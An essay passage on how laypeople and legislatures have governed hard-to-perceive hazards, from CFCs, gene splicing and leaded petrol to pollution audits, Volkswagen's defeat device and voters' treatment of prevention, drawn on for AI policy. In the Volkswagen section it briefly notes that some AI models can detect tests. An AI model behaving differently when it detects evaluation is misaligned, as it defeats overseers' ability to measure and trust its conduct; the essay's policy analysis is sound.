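Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap substitutes. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents, and few governments tried to.

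In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 since the 1960s. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, the ozone would have formed a layer about three millimetres thick before the decline and about two millimetres thick after it. Their instrument, designed in the 1920s, compared two wavelengths of sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. A NASA satellite had also recorded the drop, but the processing software had flagged such low values as probable errors. When NASA scientists rechecked the data, they could map a hole the size of a continent.

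Specialists had underestimated the ozone loss. Their models had predicted a slow loss of a few per cent because nobody had allowed for chemical reactions on the ice clouds of the Antarctic winter.

On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute. Research aircraft were measuring high levels of reactive chlorine inside it, but NASA did not announce the results until two weeks later. The negotiators had relied on the general theory that CFCs destroy ozone and on forecasts of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, without controls, Americans then alive or born by 2075 would suffer more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and over 3 million deaths.

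Voters could not feel the ozone layer thinning, so they had to judge it through measurements in Dobson units, coloured maps and forecasts of skin cancer, a disease they already feared. The forecasts also made it easier to see what a proposed limit on ozone-depleting chemicals meant. In May 1987, newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, favoured wearing hats and sunglasses over signing a treaty. Hodel disputed the reports, but people who knew no atmospheric chemistry ridiculed the idea.

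The availability of substitutes also mattered. Spray cans had cheap alternatives to CFCs, and the hypothesis that CFCs damaged the ozone layer was enough to prompt a switch. International cuts in other uses came only after the Halley Bay measurements, and after DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could supply replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The measurements, DuPont's statement and the cuts all came within about two years of each other, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone whether the measurements or the statement was decisive.

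Governments check compliance with the Montreal Protocol through yearly reports of production and trade and through atmospheric measurements. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that CFC-11, a banned gas, was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than it would have if nobody were making it. Other scientists traced much of the excess to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again. The factories responsible could not rig this check as Volkswagen rigged its diesel exhaust tests, because the gas had already left their premises. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066, after many of the people who voted for the governments that signed the treaty have died.

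### Residents as judges of gene splicing

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists themselves raised the alarm, worrying, for example, that harmless gut bacteria might acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance or cancer and then spread. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, proposed conditions for resuming them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these conditions into guidelines in June 1976. Since there were no known injuries, the guidelines graded precautions. Laboratories were graded from P1 to P4 by their physical barriers, and host bacteria received a higher EK grade the less likely they were to survive outside the laboratory.

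Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no part in decisions about gene splicing until Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the city found out. Harvard advertised a public meeting in a local paper's classifieds without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's review of it. In June 1976 a Boston weekly ran a cover story, a secretary in City Hall noticed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. If the specialists had agreed, or kept their disagreement private, residents would probably have learned nothing.

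Vellucci asked the scientists whether there was "zero risk of danger", which none of them could promise. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account in the left-wing scientists' magazine *Science for the People*. Some later histories give six months. The council also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

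A report by the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, and it would be hard to find any without a fixed view. Instead he approached residents "from different walks of life", whereas organisers of citizens' panels today usually draw lots. His list had nine places, with the health commissioner to chair, and included a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. One member had relevant training as a doctor certified in infectious diseases, but none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026).

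Sullivan asked the board a narrow question, whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Its members could hire consultants with his approval, and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans. They met twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their proposed work and to stage debates over rival safety rules, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson.

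The council rejected a total ban that Vellucci proposed, and on 7 February it passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Beyond the federal guidelines, it required:

- a safety manual and compulsory training for all laboratory staff;
- a seat for technicians, and one for an outside member of the community, on each institution's biohazards committee;
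- bacteria of at least grade EK2 in every P3 experiment;
- tests of the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- efforts to detect escaped organisms in laboratory workers, including in their gut bacteria, and a report to the city on any unusual illness.

The city banned any experiment the NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with EK2. It also created its own biohazards committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Violations carried fines of $200 a day and could lead to a facility's closure. The board could not measure the danger, so several of these rules required the laboratories to look for early signs of harm.

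Compliance was the weak point of Cambridge's ordinance. Scheffler found that the city council had accidentally repealed it in 1978, and that by the spring of 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The biotechnology company Biogen brought the repeal to light in 1980, when it wanted to open a laboratory in the city, and the council passed a new version the next year. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from nearby sewer drains. The committee still exists, and under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the federal guidelines count as approved locally unless the city's commissioner acts on them within sixty days.

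At first the council resisted the city's large employers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, but the city's health commissioner was unmoved. The employers later accepted local regulation because banks and investors wanted to know that the rules would not suddenly change. Vellucci also became more willing to accept the companies. In 1982 he told the head of another biotechnology company that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the firm, and its taxes, in Cambridge.

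Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that writers have turned the episode into a myth. Cambridge had used citizens' committees before. This one lacked the technical knowledge to assess the risk, and much of the public debate was an argument between two groups of scientists in a new setting. The NIH relaxed its rules before Harvard finished the laboratory, so nobody used it for P3 work. These are good reasons to doubt that the board changed the course of the science. They matter less to whether the board was competent, because its task was to weigh testimony, and experts from both sides thought it had done so well. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to this research anywhere, which supports the decision to let it continue. The lack of a crisis is not evidence that the extra rules helped, because laboratories without them had no crisis either.

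### Railways and electricity

Some writers argue from American history that legislators can regulate a technology by its results without mastering the engineering. In the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, Congress required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, forbade them to favour some customers over others, and set up a commission to hear complaints. State commissions later regulated the price and reliability of electricity in a similar way. Few of the legislators could have designed a locomotive or balanced a power grid, but they could identify the harm, there were few companies to regulate, and the commissions built up expertise over the years. The argument holds for harms that people can see, since a farmer could read a freight bill and everyone notices a power cut. The record is worse when outcomes are hard to see. In 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded financial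 derivatives from close supervision, and many legislators grasped the scale of the danger only when the insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008. Regulating by results also means waiting until harm occurs, which is a poor approach to a hazard whose first bad result could be a catastrophe.

### Lead in petrol and the failures that leave no law

The three main cases show that legislators and ordinary residents can set workable limits on a hazard they cannot assess alone, and they give some detail on how. They don't show how often such efforts succeed, because historians tend to study episodes that ended in a law or a public fight, and a hazard that nobody noticed produces neither. Even in the gene-splicing case, Congress debated more than a dozen bills on the research between 1976 and 1978 and, as Leber notes, could not agree on any of them.

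Polygraphs are a less famous example. In the early 1980s, American employers were giving more than a million lie detector tests a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology, although there was little evidence that the machines worked. An honest applicant who failed a test could not prove it wrong. Judges had kept the results out of many courtrooms since the 1920s, but Congress did not stop most private employers from using the tests until 1988.

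Lead in petrol took far longer to regulate. In October 1924, workers making the additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, became delirious, and five of them died. This hazard was easy to perceive, and American officials investigated it quickly. Everybody else faced a less perceptible hazard, a small daily dose of lead from exhaust fumes. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might show otherwise and recommended more research. The government left most of that research to the industry. For the next four decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by the makers of the additive, and he maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless.

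Independent measurements eventually changed the argument over leaded petrol. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and in 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then American drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting to meet limits on other pollutants. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 97 years after the deaths at Bayway.

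## Studies of what happens when pollution is measured and published

Measurements of lead and ozone seem to have led governments to act, but each happened once, alongside other changes such as the arrival of the catalytic converter. Economists have since studied cases where some cities or factories got a new instrument, auditor or kind of complaint before others did, or were chosen at random to get one. Comparing these cities or factories with the rest helps to separate the effect of measurement from that of other changes.

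### Live air readings in Chinese cities

The most harmful particles in city air are less than 2.5 micrometres across, while a human hair is 100 or more. When dense, they look like haze, which people can mistake for mist. For years Chinese cities published only a single Air Pollution Index, with no separate figure for each pollutant. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, which usually showed worse pollution than the official figures, as Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) recount in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Public distrust grew, and the Chinese government then built a network that puts hourly readings from more than 1,600 monitoring stations on public websites and phone apps.

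China's government connected cities to its public air-monitoring network in three waves, with deadlines of 1 January 2013 for 74 cities, 1 January 2014 for another 116, and November 2014 for the remaining 177. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. During 2013, people in the first group of cities could look up local air quality hour by hour, while most people in the second could not. A national event, such as a wave of news stories about smog, would have reached both groups, so it could not easily explain a gap that opened between them when the first group joined. When the second group joined a year later, the researchers could check whether the same change followed there.

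The government introduced live readings in key polluting cities first, so the comparison assumes that early and late cities would otherwise have followed the same trends. Because air quality was also changing, Barwick and colleagues tested whether the same level of pollution led to fewer deaths once a city had live readings, rather than only comparing deaths before and after. They used satellite data on pollution, which covered every city throughout the period.

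People became much more aware of pollution once the readings were public. They spent less time outdoors when the air was bad and more money on protective products, and Barwick and colleagues found that these responses reduced deaths from pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated the reduction at nearly 7%. Even on conservative estimates, the health benefits were about ten times the cost of the programme.

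People protected themselves without any factory having to emit less, because a mask helps its wearer whatever anyone else does. Someone who learnt that a frontier model was dangerous would have no equivalent of a mask and could only press others to act.

### Automatic monitors replace local officials

Before the new network, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. The central government judged local officials partly on whether they met their targets, which by then included air quality. An official could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. The new system sent each reading to the central government as the instrument took it, and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

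Greenstone and colleagues collected the exact date on which each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, connected its monitors to a new computer system. They compared the readings just before that date with those just after it, a method called regression discontinuity. Traffic, industry and weather do not all change on that day, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests a change in reporting. They used PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the equipment and method for measuring them stayed the same.

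Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after the switch and stayed high. It then averaged 99.5, so the official figures had been missing roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no jump on the same dates, so the air had not suddenly become worse.

Greenstone and colleagues estimated the gap separately for 74 cities. They found statistically significant evidence of under-reporting in 33, and in 12 of those the gap was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with higher actual pollution, so the people who most needed a warning tended to get the most misleading numbers. After the switch, online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply and stayed up. The government was publicising air pollution more widely at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the corrected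 figures.

Automation has not ended under-reporting of pollution. Slides posted for a conference discussion by ABFER (2026), an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, describe a newer study of pollution control in China, in which a reform led to collusive ties through procurement contracts, followed by under-reporting. Even when officials cannot tamper with an instrument, its readings may still depend on the contractor that runs it.

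### Citizens who complain in public

Masks and filters do not reduce pollution, and publishing emissions readings did not by itself stop many Chinese factories from breaking the law. The environment ministry automatically collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 large plants, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions, and anyone can look up the data. In 2019, more than a third of these plants still exceeded at least one emissions limit.

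Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints make a difference by randomly assigning the plants to a comparison group or to one of several kinds of complaint. Every day for eight months they checked which plants had broken a limit, and a volunteer complained about each violation by a plant in a complaint group. Some volunteers contacted the regulator or the company privately, while others posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter. The wording was essentially the same, so any difference in results between private and public complaints came from whether other people could see them. The volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

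Public complaints cut violations by more than 60% relative to the comparison group. They also reduced the sulphur dioxide concentration in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private complaints brought only modest improvements. Plants that had often broken the limits before the experiment improved most.

To test whether publicity was the reason, the researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged less than one. This made regulators 40% more likely to reply to those complaints and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the site. In the 2024 journal version, Buntaine and colleagues added that public complaints seemed to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

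To check whether regulators with limited staff had just moved their attention from one polluter to another, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that received no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was 3.5% lower in those cities, although the difference was only marginally significant.

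The volunteers did not need expertise or have to smell the pollution themselves, because they had a reading, a legal limit and an official whose job was to enforce it. It is less clear how far the result would carry over to another country, since it depended on officials who feared unrest more than upsetting a local employer. Elected officials might fear bad headlines as much as these officials feared unrest, but the experiment did not test that.

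### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Governments often rely on private auditors to measure what companies do, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test how this arrangement affects the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

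In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. A team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. On paper the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

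Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers kept 240 plants under the old rules and chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

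1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would choose.
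4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The changes support one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks. Better pay without rechecks would let auditors take the extra money and audit as they did before.

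Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. For suspended particles, the dust and soot in a boiler's exhaust, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors whom the plants had hired reported that only 7% of plants exceeded it. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also placed a suspicious number of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

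| Share of particle readings just under the limit | Auditor's report | Engineers' recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

When the engineers measured the same chimneys, they did not find the cluster just under the limit. This rules out the innocent explanation that companies were cleaning their exhaust just enough to comply.

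Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported that a reading was within the limit in 29% of cases. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). These firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

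Plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

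The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when it found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit.

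Because the trial tested the four changes as a package, it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average fall in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. If the trial had run for longer than two years, the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors. A tentative calculation put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

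Finance provides similar evidence, because companies that issue bonds usually pay the agency that rates them. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with clients. Another found that the ratings of an agency paid by bond issuers and one paid by investors differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but the reform did not pass. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, audited companies hired their auditors directly. Governments that require audits of AI developers could therefore easily default to the same arrangement, which failed in Gujarat.

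### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air monitors run only one day in six, so even accurate ones miss pollution on the other five days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which do not depend on the schedule, to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The six-day cycle suits this comparison because neither the working week nor the weather follows it, and over six weeks the monitored day falls once on each day of the week.

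The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap averaged only one or two per cent, but it was larger when pollution was already high and a city risked breaching the national standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments were deliberately helping to reduce pollution on those days. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and were closely associated with mining and wood-product manufacturing.

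The EPA's inspector general found that nearly 36% of the sites with intermittent monitors had worse air on the days when the monitors were off, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). The inspector general suggested that companies may time their heaviest emissions for those days.

Local authorities can also switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors tended to stop working on days when the local government had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. This statistical pattern does not prove that anyone acted deliberately in a particular city, but broken equipment alone would be unlikely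 to produce it.

Under the US Acid Rain Program, which covers sulphur dioxide from power plants, if a plant's data has too many gaps, the EPA fills them with the highest reading from the preceding days. Zou told Resources, an environmental economics magazine, that this gives plants a strong incentive to keep their monitors running, and that very little data is missing.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

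Volkswagen built diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds, so the wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. Volkswagen's software checked for signs like this. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog.

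According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, American law already banned "defeat devices" (ICCT 2016). These are parts that sense conditions such as temperature or vehicle speed and switch emission controls on or off in a way that weakens them in normal driving. But enforcing the ban depended on somebody noticing a violation, and neither the manufacturers' follow-up checks on cars in use nor the EPA's own spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had revealed a problem.

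ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and was not looking for fraud either. The United States had stricter limits, so in November 2012 ICCT invited bids to test cars sold there, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University that did the work. The researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, including one trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, as described in ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* Two of the cars also went through the official test in the California regulator's laboratory.

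Two Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxide on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The researchers submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and announced a voluntary recall that December, but the cars still emitted too much when California's regulators tested them again. In September 2015 the company's engineers admitted to using a defeat device. According to ICCT, the device was in about half a million cars sold in the United States since 2009, and later investigations found widespread misconduct by other manufacturers.

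Without needing to read the software, the researchers found that the same cars gave different results in a test and in ordinary use, as measured with instruments that Volkswagen did not control. Some AI models can now also detect tests, although nobody designed them to.

### Conditions that the successful cases share

In all of these studies, people measured a quantity with an agreed unit. A volunteer in China, a factory manager and a regulator could disagree about whether a limit was fair, but they all meant the same thing by a milligram of sulphur dioxide. That is why a layperson could file a complaint and an engineer could show that an auditor was wrong.

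Decades of medical research had also given people good reason to believe that higher pollution readings meant more illness and death. Without that evidence, Chinese residents would have had little reason to buy masks when the readings rose.

Volkswagen, local officials in China and hired auditors in Gujarat all produced false figures when they controlled the measurement, and accurate figures came when somebody else measured. Even then, the figures changed behaviour mainly where someone with power was prepared to act on them, as the penalties in Gujarat showed.

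AI evaluations meet the first two conditions poorly because their scores share no unit and do not reliably predict harm. A legislature cannot fix this by passing a law, but it can decide who chooses, pays and rechecks the testers. In Gujarat, changing those arrangements was enough to make the same audit firms report more honestly.

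## Election evidence on prevention and on the visible side of AI

Honest pollution readings helped mainly where officials were prepared to act on them. In a democracy, officials' willingness to act depends partly on votes, and it is hard to win votes through prevention. A town protected from a flood looks like any other town, and a prevented AI catastrophe would be even less visible. Most political science research on whether voters reward prevention is about natural disasters, because the spending, the damage and the election results are all on public record.

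### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief programmes from preparedness programmes. Relief pays for losses after a disaster, such as farmers' ruined crops. Preparedness reduces losses from the next one through flood defences, earthquake planning or training for emergency crews. Their figures for storm, flood, fire and earthquake damage came from a separate database.

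From 1985 to 2004, these disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 the figure was about one cent, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because a county in Florida differs from one in Vermont in both weather and politics. They also subtracted the national swing in each election. They tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual in the previous three years, allowing for the damage there and the party's last result.

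The party did better where relief spending had risen. An increase from $1 to $10 per person gained it about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the best estimate was slightly below zero.

Voters might have been right to ignore preparedness if it achieved little, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated what it was worth:

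1. When preparedness spending over two presidential terms was 1% higher, damage in the next term was about 0.105% lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so that reduction was worth $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of damage averted per dollar within a single term.
5. A flood wall lasts longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together shrink the value of the savings by about a third every four years. Discounting the first term as well, the savings add up to about $15 per dollar.

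The $15 is an estimate, and judging by the standard error in the first step, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably buy less if the government had already done the most urgent work. Even at $3, though, preparedness would save well more than it cost, and voters did not reward it.

Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations. Long project times did not seem to explain the result, since projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either. Voters' short memories did not seem to explain it, since looking only at spending in the year before the election gave similar results. Larger projects also did no better than small ones. One explanation partly held up. Relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, and relief that went to local governments, for example to clear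 debris, won none. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the data cannot show whether a cheque for strengthening one's own roof would have been popular.

A safety requirement on AI developers benefits the public as a whole and pays no individual directly. In these data, benefits of that kind won no votes, even after a disaster.

### Whether voters undervalue prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers have mostly accepted the voting pattern but debated what it implies about voters.

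*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them at very high rates. This happens because voters cannot tell whether a particular project is needed, and a corrupt politician can profit from an unnecessary one. Suppose one mayor in ten is corrupt and always builds a sea wall for the kickbacks. Honest mayors build one only if the town needs it, which is true of one town in five. Among 100 mayors, all ten corrupt ones and 18 of the 90 honest ones build walls. A voter who sees a new wall should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the mayor is corrupt from 10% to 36%. This gives an honest mayor who wants another term a reason not to build a necessary wall.

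This argument applies well to hidden hazards, because only specialists can judge whether a precaution is necessary. A minister who set up an expensive AI inspectorate might face the same suspicion from voters who could not tell whether it was protecting them or handing out jobs.

Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, looked for this kind of doubt among 810 people in villages in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament whose records on a recent flood varied at random. Candidates gained more support for working on relief than for working on a preparedness plan. But when people learned that a plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as relief that reached the village. Villagers apparently wanted prevention but did not expect it to work.

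Corruption did not seem to explain their doubts, since a candidate's preparedness work earned similar support whether or not the candidate had been convicted of corruption. This is only a weak test of Gailmard and Patty's model, because Hartmann told people about the convictions, whereas voters in the model do not know who is corrupt.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People whose households had suffered a disaster in the past ten years did not want to spend more on preparedness than other people did. Neither did people in counties with heavy recorded damage or many injuries.

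Information had more effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of the sample that, according to experts, more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness about $50 million on average, compared with $44 million among people who had read nothing about either policy. The gain was similar for Republicans and Democrats but modest for such a dramatic claim, and the survey could not show whether it lasted.

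If AI is similar, a serious accident would not by itself make its victims more supportive of prevention, but credible figures for the damage averted might, and no such figures exist for AI. An accident can still create a brief opportunity for preventive measures. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina, and in 2006, the year after it, the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern.

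*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges Healy and Malhotra most directly. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted government also put prevention first. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

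Gilens and colleagues also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either more prevention or more relief. Prevention spending gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as relief spending. They argued that real politicians miss out on this reward because voters rarely hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news.

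People can easily favour a tax rise in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had called solely on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums called by state legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention below the average. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes, and some came soon after a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will sometimes pay for prevention, as Texans did when they approved $800 million for flood works.

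The election results, the Malawi experiment and the surveys together favour the view that voters value prevention but seldom reward it, because they don't know who provided it or whether it worked. The evidence fits this view better than the idea that voters care only about the cure. The view is not certain, since Healy and Malhotra did not measure news coverage, and their finding that large projects won no more votes than small ones is hard to reconcile with it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. That advice is safest for officials who can make their work known.

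A referendum avoids much of this difficulty. Voters do not need to remember who built what, because the ballot paper describes the precaution and they vote on it directly.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, AI was on the ballot through local measures about data centres. These buildings house computers that store data and run online services, and the largest train and run AI models. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and found that voters had sided against the industry in 40, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. Other counts include 45 or more measures and show the same overall pattern.

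The measures varied widely. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, lists five complete bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month pauses in Maine and two votes in Illinois that only expressed opposition. Other measures changed zoning rules or required a public vote on large projects. The complete bans in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, won 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

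One of the strictest measures was in Kansas, where voters banned "high-impact" data centres for ten years, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports. The ban covers any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. A measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, required voters' approval before the city could allow development costing more than $450 million on the empty parts of a former industrial site. According to Ballotpedia (2026), a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus there with 11 buildings.

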